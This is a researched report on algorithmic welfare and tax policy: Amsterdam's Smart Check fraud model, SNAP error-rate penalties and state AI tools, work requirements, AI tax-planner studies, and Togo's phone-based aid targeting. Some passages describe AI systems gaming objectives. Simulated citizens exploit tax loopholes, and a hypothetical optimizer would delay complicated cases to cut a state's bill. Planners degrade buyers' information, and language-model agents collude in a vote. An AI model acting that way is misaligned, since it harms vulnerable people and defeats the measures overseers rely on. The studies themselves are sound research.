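Here p is the base rate, the share of the group that needs investigating. If p differs between groups and the other two terms on the right are the same, the wrongful-flag rates must differ. The exception is a perfect model, which flags nobody wrongly in any group.

Lighthouse Reports calls this kind of trade-off mathematically guaranteed, which is slightly too strong. An imperfect model can equalize both wrongful-flag rates and precision if it catches different shares of the real cases in each group. For example, it could catch 80 of the 200 real cases in group A while wrongly flagging 40 people, and 90 of the 100 in group B while wrongly flagging 45. Both groups would then have a wrongful-flag rate of 5% and a precision of 67%. But the model would miss 60% of real cases in A and only 10% in B, which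 many people would also consider unfair.

Smart Check had this problem because its groups had different base rates. The original model's figures imply that 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of non-Dutch applicants in the data needed investigating. Some of that gap might reflect prejudice in how staff labeled the cases. If so, the real base rates were closer together than these figures.

### The first test and the reweighting

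The designers first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the cases it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It did not use nationality, so other inputs must have carried some of the same information.

The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch citizens more often.

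To correct the model, the designers changed how much each training case counted. Suppose the data contain 100 people with a Western nationality, 40 of them investigation-worthy, and 100 with a non-Western nationality, 60 of them investigation-worthy. A common method gives a weight of 1.25 to the 40 Western cases that were investigation-worthy and the 40 non-Western cases that were not. Everyone else gets 0.83. After weighting, half of each group is investigation-worthy, so the model is less likely to treat signs of a foreign background as signs of risk.

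Amsterdam's weights followed the same pattern, and they nearly eliminated the gap between the two nationality groups in how often people were wrongly flagged. But the gap in the share of each group's flags that were wrong grew substantially. The model also became less fair to full-time parents, whom the city had not tried to protect. An AI policy optimizer set to equalize one measure between two groups could shift harm in the same way, and its score would not show the shift.

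Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected that a model can treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in particular neighborhoods. A city could test more combinations of traits, but each group would be smaller and the results less reliable.

### The live pilot

The Smart Check pilot screened nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. Sources give different start dates, ranging from March to June. The table shows who was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage.

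| Stage | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, test | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, test | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Lighthouse Reports could not identify a cause for the reversal, and chance may have played a part. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 5% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean 49 wrongful flags instead of 40. That difference of nine people could easily be due to chance. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the difference would be 35 people, which is harder to attribute to chance.

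Accounts also conflict on whether the model beat caseworkers. In earlier internal tests it was 20% more accurate. Lighthouse Reports found that in the pilot it led to more investigations but was hardly better at finding applications that warranted one. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to outperform the old method in the final evaluation, with fewer false positives.

Sources disagree about whether the pilot compared Smart Check directly with caseworkers. Pulitzer Center writes that a human reviewed the same applications alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced the old screening entirely, which left no caseworker results from the same period. The city also failed to reproduce some of its earlier figures exactly. The pilot therefore did not establish that Smart Check was better than the caseworkers it was meant to replace.

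A badly chosen threshold probably explains the extra investigations. The model was trained on data in which about half of the cases were worth investigating. If the true share among new applicants was 7%, and nothing else differed, then a score at the 0.56 threshold meant a real probability of only about 9%. By Elkan's formula for weighing the two errors, a 56% threshold is appropriate when a needless flag is slightly worse than a missed case, and a 9% threshold when a missed case is about ten times worse. The city may therefore have unintentionally given little weight to needless investigations, even though it built the model to reduce them.

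The designers could have fixed this by raising the threshold, and they wanted about another year to work on the model. But in late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not rule out discrimination. The city council agreed in April 2024. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

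### Whether to use such models at all

After ending Smart Check, the city went back to caseworkers whose bias it had just measured, so discrimination continued. The city has postponed a promised report on that bias several times. Loek Berkers, a former Smart Check data scientist, told Pulitzer Center's reporters that returning to the old process was also a decision, with biases of its own. This is a good argument for fraud models, because a city can test a model on thousands of past cases, publish the results and adjust the threshold in an afternoon, but it can't do any of this with a caseworker's intuition.

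Targeting can also spare people home visits, which Amsterdam's welfare office made to every applicant until 2007. Careful testing did protect people, because the pilot ended after a few months, whereas Robodebt ran for four years.

One argument against the model is that it offered little benefit for its risks. The city itself forecast that it would keep at most 125 people out of debt collection, in a city with around 35,000 welfare recipients. One council member suggested that the money could have paid for more staff to contact people in person. Claimants may also resist even a model that performs well. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that offering benefit recipients a right of appeal only slightly increased their trust in AI.

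De Zwart asked why Amsterdam did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to social assistance but had not applied. An error by such a system might waste an official's time or disappoint someone, but it would not put an innocent person under investigation. The city has used a more limited tool since July 2025, according to Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*. It identifies requests for local tax relief that qualify, and staff make the final decision, but it helps only people who have already applied.

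### Where fraud models stand in 2026

Amsterdam's welfare department says it will not use AI again to evaluate applicants. Rotterdam suspended its model after journalists found it biased against women, parents and people who were not native Dutch speakers.

Dutch law does not rule out such models. According to a document in Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's official publications, the Data Protection Authority has concluded that agencies need no special legislation to select cases by automated profiling, as long as a human meaningfully reviews each case before any consequences follow. Much depends on what counts as a consequence, because an investigation can delay a payment that someone needs for food, even if a human later clears them.

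In November 2026, IBTimes UK reported that the UK Department for Work and Pensions' test of a model that selects Universal Credit claims for review had raised concerns about bias, transparency and stress for claimants. The department said in October that it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. The test is consistent with that statement, because a review checks whether a claim is correct and need not involve any suspicion of fraud. But the distinction may not matter much to a claimant who has to find old documents at short notice.

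That statement answered a member of parliament who had asked how many claims AI models had referred since 2023, how many referrals officials had upheld, and how the results differed by protected characteristic, such as race or sex. The reply, in the UK Parliament record, contains none of these figures. According to the reply, the department has committed to gross savings of £14.6 billion from fraud, error and debt work by 2030–31, partly by extending its reviews of Universal Credit claims. The target also covers thousands of extra staff and new legal powers, so it does not show that the model has a savings quota. But it gives the department a reason to value reviews that cut payments, as Robodebt's savings target did. Amsterdam published its model's design and let outsiders check the error rates for each group. Without similar figures from the UK test, nobody outside the department can tell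 whom the model wrongly selects.

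## Error-rate penalties and work requirements in US aid programs

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a federal law enacted in July 2025, ties US states' budgets to a measure of how accurately they pay food aid. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, once called food stamps) helps about 36 million people buy groceries. States decide who qualifies, but the federal government has always paid for the benefits. Several states have responded to the law by buying AI tools that look for mistakes. The law also expanded SNAP's work requirement and created a national one for Medicaid, the public health insurance program for low-income people.

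### How the penalty works

From October 2027, most states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the cost of SNAP benefits. The table applies the cost-share tiers set out in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance* (Bauer and Schanzenbach, 2026) to a state that issues $2 billion in benefits a year.

| Payment error rate | State's share | Annual bill |
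|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% | $0 |
| 6–7.99% | 5% | $100 million |
| 8–9.99% | 10% | $200 million |
| 10% or more | 15% | $300 million |

A state at 5.99% owes nothing, and one at 6% owes $100 million.

States with SNAP error rates of 13.33% or more get a delay of one or two years before the penalty applies, so a state that lowers its rate can end up paying sooner. New Jersey cut its rate from 14.33% in 2024 to 6.86% in 2025 and may now owe about $100 million in the first year, while Georgia, at 15.21%, would owe nothing. These estimates come from Bergh and Rosenbaum (2026), *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift’s Harm to Low-Income Families*, published by a think tank that wants Congress to repeal the penalty. Bergh and Rosenbaum expect up to 35 states to pay a total of roughly $9 billion that year.

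The US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which oversees SNAP, says the penalties will hold states accountable for waste. The national error rate was 10.62% in fiscal year 2025, or $10.1 billion in improper payments (USDA, 2026). The government has a reasonable case for some penalty, since a state that pays the wrong amount is mostly spending federal money.

### What the error rate leaves out

The rate is a share of the money that states pay out:

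payment error rate = (overpayments + underpayments) / total benefits paid

The SNAP payment error rate adds overpayments and underpayments together, so overpaying one family by $100 and underpaying another by $100 counts as $200 of error. In 2025, overpayments equaled 9.28% of benefits and underpayments 1.33%. USDA's *Quality Control (QC) Error Tolerance Threshold for Fiscal Year (FY) 2026* (2025) sets the threshold at $58, and reviewers ignore most errors at or below that amount. The rate does not measure fraud, and Bergh and Rosenbaum report that state agencies caused more than half of the overpaid dollars in 2023.

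If a state refuses an eligible family, its payment error rate does not change. As the anti-hunger group FRAC (2026) points out, a state that refused every applicant would have no payment errors.

The government tracks refusals and terminations through a separate case and procedural error rate, which was 43.81% in 2024, according to USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025). USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2024) explains that the rate also covers late decisions and unclear notices, so a state can correctly refuse someone and still make an error by sending a bad letter. FRAC therefore goes too far in treating the rate as the share of eligible people whom states wrongly turned away or cut off.

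The second measure also misses some of the harm. FRAC says that if an applicant cannot reach a caseworker for the required interview, the state records the denial as proper. People who give up before applying appear in neither rate.

States with an above-average rate on the second measure must write a corrective action plan, according to USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program State Requirements for Corrective Action Plans* (2023), but they face no comparable financial penalty. In 2018, Congress abolished the bonuses for good performance, including those for this measure.

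A state with a low payment error rate may handle refusals well or badly. In 2025, the payment error rate was 2.47% in South Dakota and 5.54% in Utah, and neither state would owe anything at those rates. On the second measure, South Dakota's rate in 2024 was 7.07% and Utah's was 67.15%.

### How stricter checks can look like improvement

Suppose a state pays $1.5 billion to households with simple finances and $500 million to households with irregular work or changing membership. All of them are eligible, but the state gets some amounts wrong, with an error rate of 5% for the simple cases and 25% for the complicated ones. The state then demands more documents, which corrects no errors, but some of the complicated households cannot produce them and drop out.

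| | Before | 60% of complicated cases drop out | All complicated cases drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits paid | $2,000 million | $1,700 million | $1,500 million |
| Payment errors | $200 million | $125 million | $75 million |
| Error rate | 10% | 7.4% | 5% |
| State's bill | $300 million | $85 million | $0 |

In the middle column, the state saves $215 million and eligible families lose $300 million in benefits, but the state is no better at calculating what a family should get. In practice, checks would also catch some mistakes, but one cannot tell from the error rate alone how much of an improvement came from accuracy and how much from lost claimants.

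Arizona may be an example. Bergh and Rosenbaum report that after the law passed, the state refused applicants who could not document who lived in their home, even when officials had no reason to doubt them. Some applicants said they were told to get a signed statement that nobody else lived with them. The state had also laid off hundreds of eligibility workers, so people could not get through by phone. The number of Arizonans on SNAP fell by more than half in ten months. The state has since dropped the household rule.

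*Enrollment in SNAP grocery aid is dropping faster than expected* (Mulvihill and Schuettler, Associated Press, August 2026) found that national SNAP enrollment fell by more than 13% in a year. The error-rate penalty is only one possible reason. *Trump-backed SNAP changes lead to sharp cuts in food assistance* (Scripps News, 2026) also lists new work rules and administrative backlogs, and the law directly removed some immigrants' eligibility.

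States can reduce errors without driving people away. Iowa's Department of Health and Human Services (2026) credits clearer policies and better staff training for the state's 5.34% error rate in 2025. But training a new eligibility worker often takes a year or more, and the federal government cut its share of states' administrative costs from 50% to 25% starting in October 2026.

A state's measured error rate may not show a real improvement. Federal reviewers checked only 155 to 428 cases per state in 2023, and Bauer and Schanzenbach put the average standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) at 1.1 percentage points. If a state's true rate is 9%, its measured rate has about an 18% chance of falling below 8% and the same chance of being 10% or more. If the state issues $2 billion in benefits, sampling error could raise or lower its bill by $100 million. An older federal penalty,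 still in force, allows for this by using the low end of the margin of error over two consecutive years.

Bauer and Schanzenbach conclude that so much randomness weakens the incentive to run the program better. The incentive to shrink the program weakens less, because a state that owes 10% of benefits always pays less when fewer people enroll.

### AI tools that flag SNAP cases

Michigan's health department uses a tool called MiCARA, which combines AI with fixed rules, to check cases for errors and inconsistencies before staff approve them. David Knezek, the department's chief operating officer, told state senators in March 2026 that the tool had reviewed 17,500 cases in three months and had found more than $150,000 in potential payment errors in about 1,500 of them, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026). That is about $100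 per case. *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, a Newsweek article by Blake, spreads the $150,000 across all 17,500 reviews, which would make the average less than $9.

Neither figure shows whether the tool is accurate, because a case flagged as a potential error may turn out to be correct. Blake reports that Michigan has not disclosed how often the tool wrongly flags a case. The department says that eligibility staff, not the software, make every decision.

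At a SNAP payment error rate of 9.89%, Michigan could owe about $300 million in the first year. Getting the rate below 8% would halve that amount. The state is spending $37.5 million to lower the rate, according to McClallen (2026) in *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate*.

States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) quotes Knezek as saying the tool could target cases likely to contain payment errors and also those "most likely for fraud". Payment errors are not necessarily fraud. The causes listed by the department, MDHHS, include misapplied policy, poor case documentation and data-entry mistakes. A caseworker who thinks a flag means fraud may treat an applicant as dishonest because a colleague mistyped a number.

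Michigan has made that kind of mistake before. The state used its unemployment system, MiDAS, to accuse about 40,000 people of fraud in the system's first two years, starting in 2013. The state auditor later reviewed 22,000 of the cases and found that 93% involved no fraud. One cause was that MiDAS, like Robodebt, averaged people's income instead of checking individual paychecks.

In July 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Michigan, a civil rights group, requested records of how the SNAP tool performs, including its error rates for applicants with limited English. In its letter, *Michigan's Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications* (2026), the group argued that the penalty encourages states to refuse benefits when in doubt. It also asked whether Michigan had obtained the federal approval that states need before using machine learning to assess SNAP benefits.

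Nevada, West Virginia and Florida are also paying for AI tools. The figures below come from Blake's account, which draws on a Proof News investigation, and from Bergh and Rosenbaum's estimates.

| State | Spending on AI | 2025 error rate | Possible first-year bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | about $1 million | 6.22% | $50 million |
| West Virginia | nearly $900,000 | 6.69% | $30 million |
| Florida | $4 million approved | 12.97% | $900 million |

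Nevada's software gives each suspected error a risk score so that staff can check the worst cases first. Its vendor, SAS, says the software helped find $130,000 in monthly overpayments during its first two months. Judging by its possible bill, Nevada pays about $1 billion a year in benefits. Eliminating $130,000 of errors a month would therefore lower its error rate by about 0.16 points, which is most of the 0.22-point reduction it needs. Even a modest tool could save a state near a threshold far more than the tool costs.

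Nevada says the software has not caused any wrongful refusals or delays. West Virginia expects to have the same system fully running by early 2027. In Florida, seven Democratic members of Congress called AI a "relatively unproven technology" for finding SNAP errors. Marketplace's November 30 radio report, *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026), described the systems states are buying as untested.

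All the published results are measured in money. To judge the tools, we would also need to know how many flags staff confirmed, how long flagged families waited for food aid and how many gave up. A state could use the same software to find applications it had wrongly refused, but the penalty gives it no financial reason to. An AI policy optimizer set to minimize the state's bill would learn to delay complicated cases, because delayed payments don't count toward the error rate.

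### The case for work requirements

Work requirements can also remove eligible people through paperwork, though their stated purpose is different. Supporters argue that unconditional aid discourages work, that a job is the best route out of poverty, and that taxpayers can fairly expect something in return from adults who can work. President Trump's Council of Economic Advisers made the economic case in a 2018 report, *Expanding Work Requirements in Non-Cash Welfare Programs*, which drew heavily on the experience of cash welfare in the 1990s.

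There is fairly good evidence on work requirements in cash welfare. A federal evaluation randomly assigned single parents to 11 welfare-to-work programs or to a comparison group. Most of the programs raised employment and earnings over five years, but the gains faded. Family incomes changed little because benefits fell as earnings rose. These programs also helped people look for work or train for it, so a rule that only requires proof of hours may not have the same effect.

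The evidence from SNAP is less favorable. *Employed in a SNAP?* (Gray et al., 2023) compared people in Virginia just above and below age 50, the age at which the work requirement then ended. The requirement reduced SNAP participation by 53% among the adults it covered, with no detectable effect on employment and only weak signs of higher earnings. Homeless people were especially likely to lose their benefits.

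The 2025 law extended SNAP's work requirement to more people, including older adults. The federal government waited more than 11 months to send states detailed guidance, and by then some states had wrongly applied the requirement to older people who were exempt, according to Bergh and Rosenbaum.

### Arkansas's Medicaid experiment

In June 2018 Arkansas began requiring some Medicaid recipients aged 30 to 49 to work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month. The state exempted many of them automatically using data it already held. The rest had to report their activities, at first only through a website. Anyone who failed to comply for three months lost coverage for the rest of the calendar year. More than 18,000 people lost coverage before a federal judge stopped the program in March 2019.

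Sommers and colleagues (2019), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, surveyed low-income adults in Arkansas and three other states by telephone in 2016 and 2018. They compared Arkansans aged 30 to 49, the group subject to the work requirement, with other age groups and with people in the other states. The share of this group without insurance rose from 10.5% to 14.5%. Its employment rate fell from 42.4% to 38.9%, but employment also fell in the comparison groups, so the requirement had no clear effect on work.

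More than 95% of the people subject to Arkansas's Medicaid work requirement already met it or should have been exempt. Coverage still fell, and a third of those subject to the requirement had heard nothing about it. The state treated a missing report as proof that a person was not working, much as the workhouse test had treated refusal to enter the workhouse as proof that a person had other means of support.

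The first survey took place only months after the program began, perhaps too soon for people to find jobs. But a follow-up by the same team in 2020 still found no employment gain after 18 months. Most of the coverage losses had reversed by then because the court had ended the requirement. Half of the people who had lost Medicaid reported serious problems with medical debt.

### Georgia and the national rule

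Georgia attached its work requirement to a new benefit. Since July 2023, adults below the poverty line who don't otherwise qualify for Medicaid have been able to get it by documenting 80 hours a month of work or similar activity. Officials expected at least 25,000 people to enroll in the first year, but a little over 4,000 did. The Government Accountability Office, a federal watchdog, reported in 2025 that the program had spent about twice as much on administration as on health care.

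The people who did enroll were better off, since Georgia had not offered them Medicaid before. But the number of people the program deterred is harder to measure than the number Arkansas removed, because Georgia has no list of those who looked at the application and gave up.

The 2025 law required states that had extended Medicaid to more low-income adults to introduce an 80-hour requirement by January 1, 2027, though the federal government could give a state until the end of 2028. Nebraska announced that it would start early, on May 1, 2026. The rule covers adults aged 19 to 64 but exempts groups such as parents of children aged 13 or under and medically frail people. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the requirement would leave about five million more people uninsured by 2034.

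The law requires states to check data they already have, such as payroll records, before asking people for proof. This could prevent much of what went wrong in Arkansas. Suppose 1,000 adults in a state are subject to the rule, and 950 of them comply or are exempt. If automated checks confirm 70% of those 950, the other 285 have to send documents. If a quarter of them fail to, 71 people wrongly lose coverage, more than the 50 the rule was meant to catch. If the checks confirm 90%, the number falls to about 24. The people the checks miss would tend to be those whose work or illness is poorly documented in official records, such as casual workers and people with undiagnosed conditions.

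## AI systems that design taxes or choose aid recipients

The AI tools that US states are buying for SNAP look for mistakes in applying eligibility rules that lawmakers wrote. An AI policy optimizer would choose the rules. Since 2020, researchers have built AI planners that set taxes in simulated economies. Togo's government went beyond simulation and used machine learning to decide who would receive cash.

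### How an AI tax planner learns

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) describes a planner built at the software company Salesforce. The planner governs four or ten simulated citizens, who move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for coins. The most skilled citizen can earn up to three times as much per house as the least skilled. Each citizen tries to get more coins for less work.

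At the start of each tax year, the planner sets rates for seven income brackets. It receives data on what citizens own and earn, but not on how skilled they are. The simulation collects the tax and divides it equally among the citizens.

Planner and citizens both use reinforcement learning, which means that they try actions and gradually shift toward those that raised their scores. Training everyone at once tends to fail. A beginner who earns little, pays heavy tax and loses points for effort may conclude that it is best to do nothing. The researchers therefore trained the system in stages:

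1. Citizens learn to earn a living without taxes, while the simulation gradually raises the cost of work.
2. The simulation imposes nearly random taxes, low at first, so that citizens learn how to respond to many different rates.
3. The planner begins choosing rates that raise a welfare score, and the citizens keep adapting to its choices.

### What the welfare score rewards

One of the scores Zheng and colleagues used is equality times productivity. Productivity is total income. Equality is:

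equality = 1 − N/(N − 1) × Gini index

Here N is the number of people, and the Gini index is a standard measure of inequality. Equality is 1 if everyone has the same income and 0 if one person has all of it.

For four people, multiplying this by total income gives a simpler formula:

score = 2 × lowest income + 1⅓ × second lowest + ⅔ × third lowest + 0 × highest

An extra coin adds two points if it goes to the poorest person and none if it goes to the richest. The table compares two economies of four people, with the better result in bold.

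| | Economy A | Economy B |
|---|---|---|
| Incomes | 10, 50, 50, 50 | 25, 25, 25, 30 |
| Total income | **160** | 105 |
| Equality | 0.75 | **0.95** |
| Equality × productivity | **120** | 100 |
| Income of the poorest person | 10 | **25** |

A planner that maximizes equality times productivity would choose A, while one that maximizes the lowest income would choose B. If a person needs 20 coins to eat, one citizen in four goes hungry in A, even though A has the higher product.

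Zheng and colleagues found a similar reversal when they compared US-style tax rates with rates from a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which uses the spread of incomes and how strongly earnings respond to tax. The Saez rates always scored higher on the sum of citizens' utilities, with more weight on poorer citizens, but the US-style rates often scored higher on equality multiplied by productivity.

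More training cannot settle which score to use. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, point out that even giving everyone equal weight is a value judgment.

### The AI Economist's gains and a tax loophole

In a simple economy where people make one decision and do not affect each other, the AI planner set almost the same tax rates as the Saez formula, which is optimal there. In the grid economy with four citizens, it beat the formula by 12% on equality times productivity and by 8% on weighted utility. With ten citizens, the margins were 8.6% and 2%. An earlier paper on the system, *The AI Economist* (2020), reports 47% more equality and 11% less productivity than with no taxes.

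The planner did better partly because the formula assumes that one person's response to tax does not affect anyone else. In the simulation, a higher rate on the most skilled builder led that builder to buy less wood and stone, so the poorest citizens, who sold these materials, earned less. Real economies have effects like this too, and the best argument for simulating a policy is that it can reveal them before a law passes.

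The simulated citizens also learned to lower their taxes by shifting income between years. Suppose the tax takes 50% of the first 160 coins a year and 10% of anything above that. A citizen who earns 200 coins in each of two years pays 168 in total, while one who earns 400 in one year and nothing in the next pays 104. The planner still scored higher than the alternatives, so it performed well despite one form of the behavior that Goodhart's law describes.

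But the citizens could change only the timing of their income. They could not hide it, because the simulation recorded every coin. The planner also got its data directly, whereas China's grain planners depended on local officials who exaggerated harvests. The simulation included no citizens who were too ill to work, and it did not allow citizens to leave.

A real taxpayer might also struggle to challenge the planner's rates. The rates rose and fell from one bracket to the next, and Zheng and colleagues wrote that the economy was too complex to explain them intuitively. They said the results were not ready for use as real policy. A follow-up paper, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), does not endorse real-world use of its AI policies either.

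### Letting players vote on the rule

Researchers at the AI company DeepMind tried to avoid choosing a welfare score themselves. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a planner to win votes from people who had played an online game for real money under the planner's rules.

Each group had four players. One received 10 coins a round, and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10. All four could keep their coins or put them into a shared fund, which grew by 60% before a rule divided it among them.

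Suppose the rich player contributes 5 of 10 coins, and three poor players each contribute both of their coins. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. The table shows how three familiar rules would divide it.

| Payment rule | Rich player receives | Each poor player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

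The last rule rewards poor players for contributing a large share of what they have. But the rich player who contributes ends up with 7.5 coins, compared with 10 for contributing nothing, and if the rich player stops contributing, there is less for everyone.

To find a more popular rule, Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate how earlier players contributed and voted. They then trained the planner to win these networks' votes and tested its rule on new people. The rule also paid people roughly according to the fraction they contributed, but gave almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half.

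The planner's rule won 66% of votes against equal shares, 61% against payment based on the number of coins each player contributed, and 54.5% against payment based on the fraction of their coins each player contributed. It had no clear advantage over payment by fraction when the rich player had five times as much as the others. It also won 63% of votes against people trained and paid to divide the fund.

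The researchers then trained another planner on simulated players who maximized their own winnings. When incomes were unequal, this planner gave most of the fund to the poor majority. When real people played, the rich soon stopped contributing, which left the poor worse off too. Overall, 57% of people preferred the planner trained on imitations of real players. A policy that does well in simulation can therefore fail if the simulation is wrong about how people behave.

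Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a planner trained to win votes could favor a majority at a minority's expense. Their game also left out people who cannot contribute. Paying almost nothing to anyone who gives little may work well against freeloaders, but it would also punish someone too sick to contribute. The workhouse test had the same weakness. Koster and colleagues reject "AI government" and want elected representatives to keep control of how policies are carried out.

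### Language models as planners and citizens

More recent studies use language models as both planner and citizens. The LLM Economist, described in the opening section, simulates up to a hundred workers. Its planner's tax rates raised the welfare score by 93% compared with US federal rates, while Saez-style rates, which the researchers found by adjusting the planner's solution, raised it by 114%. The Saez rates also scored higher than the planner's in a simpler version with three tax brackets.

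*TaxAgent* (2025) reports the opposite result. Its language-model planner achieved a better social outcome than the Saez rates by increasing equality without much loss of productivity. The two studies used different simulated economies, so a finance ministry cannot determine from them which method would set better taxes.

The 93% gain is also hard to interpret because this version of the score included the penalty for dissatisfied workers. Karten and colleagues set that penalty so high that a mismatch of one bracket halved a worker's utility. A planner could therefore raise the score substantially by satisfying simulated workers, even if nobody's income rose.

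The planner's performance depended heavily on its instructions. It reached 85% of the best possible score when the researchers told it both to explore new tax rates and to settle on the best ones it had found. Without the sentence about settling, it reached 63%. It reached 90% with long tax years but only 62% with very short ones, because it changed taxes before workers had adapted.

In one three-worker run of the voting version, two workers kept putting each other in charge of taxes, and the third ended up with about 25% less utility. The workers could object by voting, but this did not protect the one who was outnumbered.

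Karten and colleagues list several limits of their simulation. Workers' skills never change, and they adjust their hours immediately. The researchers matched workers to census totals for each characteristic separately, so unusual combinations, such as an older worker in a low-paid trade, may be too common or too rare. They also used one small language model throughout, and a stronger one might find better tax rates or better loopholes.

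### Steering what people learn

An AI system can also change people's choices by controlling how clearly it informs them. *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) studies people who decide one after another whether to buy a car that may be good or bad. Each person sees what earlier people chose and receives a private message about the car. A planner can pay to make these messages more or less reliable, but can't lie, and everyone knows how reliable the messages are.

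Suppose people are 70% confident that the car is good. If messages are right 80% of the time, a negative one lowers a buyer's confidence to about 37%, and the buyer walks away. If the planner cuts the messages' reliability to 65%, a negative one lowers confidence only to about 56%, and the buyer still buys. Everyone then buys regardless of the message, so later buyers learn nothing from earlier purchases.

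When the car was bad, planners whose gowas to sell it cut buyers' welfare by 40–50%, whether the planner followed the mathematically best strategy or was a language model that chose its own. A planner whose goal was to help buyers choose correctly raised their welfare, so the harm came from the objective.

The buyers in these tests were mathematical models or language models, and Arghal and colleagues list the lack of human data as a limitation. The buyers also faced a single yes-or-no choice with a correct answer. A welfare office could create a similar problem if its chatbot gave vague answers about eligibility and the office gained when fewer people claimed benefits. People who saw that their neighbors had not applied might then assume they did not qualify either.

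### Choosing aid recipients in Togo

Togo provides stronger evidence for calculation because real people received money. In April 2020 the government launched Novissi, an emergency program that paid about $10 every two weeks by mobile phone. It began with informal workers around the capital, Lomé, who had lost work in the COVID-19 lockdown. The government then wanted to reach poor people in the countryside but had no register of household incomes, and its last census was from 2011.

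In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) worked with Togo's government to choose aid recipients. They used satellite images to find the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative areas. They also surveyed phone users and trained a model to predict poverty from phone-use records. The program then paid the people in those cantons whom the model ranked as poorest.

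The program could afford to pay 29% of people in these areas. The table shows exclusion errors, measured here as the share of the poorest 29% whom each method would miss. The national program is hypothetical.

| Method | Rural program | National program |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger areas) | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
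| People who spend least on their phones | 68% | 60% |
| Informal workers (Novissi's original rule) | 78% | 76% |
| People in the poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Proxy means test using a full register | no data | 37% |

In the rural program, the phone model missed fewer poor people than any other method Togo could have used. Nationally, choosing farm workers would have done slightly better. A full register would have done better still, but Togo could not realistically have built one during the pandemic. Aiken and colleagues report that methods based on a register would have missed 37–46% of the poor nationally.

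Targeting also compared well with paying everyone. Sharing the rural program's $4 million equally among its 154,238 registrants would have given each about $26, while paying only 29% of them would have given each recipient about $89. Aiken and colleagues calculated that every targeting method they tested could produce more total welfare than paying everyone equally, given a well-chosen number of recipients. The calculation assumes that extra money matters more to poorer people. Its result goes against Cornia and Stewart's conclusion from older programs that universal benefits usually did better.

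The rural error rates are less certain than they look because the phone survey could not measure consumption. The researchers instead used a proxy means test as the true measure of poverty, and that test explained only about 48% of the variation in consumption. The 53% error rate therefore measures how often two proxies gave different results.

The model also went out of date quickly. When the model or its phone data were about 18 months old, the share of selected people who were actually poor fell by 10–14%, which erased most of the advantage over choosing recipients by area. China's grain quotas had the same weakness because they relied on old harvests.

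### People missing from the phone data

Most people who missed out on Novissi did so before the model ranked anyone. About 40% of eligible people tried to register, and 72% of those who tried succeeded. If these rates applied equally to 1,000 of the poorest people, about 400 would try, 288 would succeed, and the model would select 135 of them. A perfect model would select all 288, but better prediction could not help the 712 who did not register.

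Some of these people had no phone. In rural areas, 33% of women owned one, compared with 71% of men. Aiken and colleagues found that the model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men, but they could test this only in households with phone records. An audit can therefore find a model fair even if the program as a whole reaches fewer women. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of the field, warns that digital targeting may miss the most marginalized people where few of them own phones.

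Others had phones but no usable history. About 27% of registrations did not match any phone records, probably because people had bought new SIM cards or rarely used their old ones. The model's accuracy also varied between regions of Togo, according to *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022).

People might also change how they use their phones if they knew it affected their benefits. Novissi's expansion was new, so they had little time to learn this. In a permanent program, they could make fewer calls in the months before applying. Aiken and colleagues warn that people could game the simple rule based on phone spending in this way. A complex model is harder to game but also harder for a rejected applicant to understand.

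### Later tests in other countries

Phone data worked less well in some other places. *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach in Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Togo. It measured accuracy by correlation, where 0 means that predictions are useless and 1 means that they match perfectly. For household assets, the correlation ranged from 0.20 in Afghanistan to 0.59 in Togo. The samples probably explain part of this gap, because the Afghan one covered only rural households in one province, where differences in wealth are harder to detect.

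The correlation for food security never exceeded 0.17. Phone records are therefore better at finding people who have been poor for a long time than people who are going hungry now, which is a serious weakness in an emergency program.

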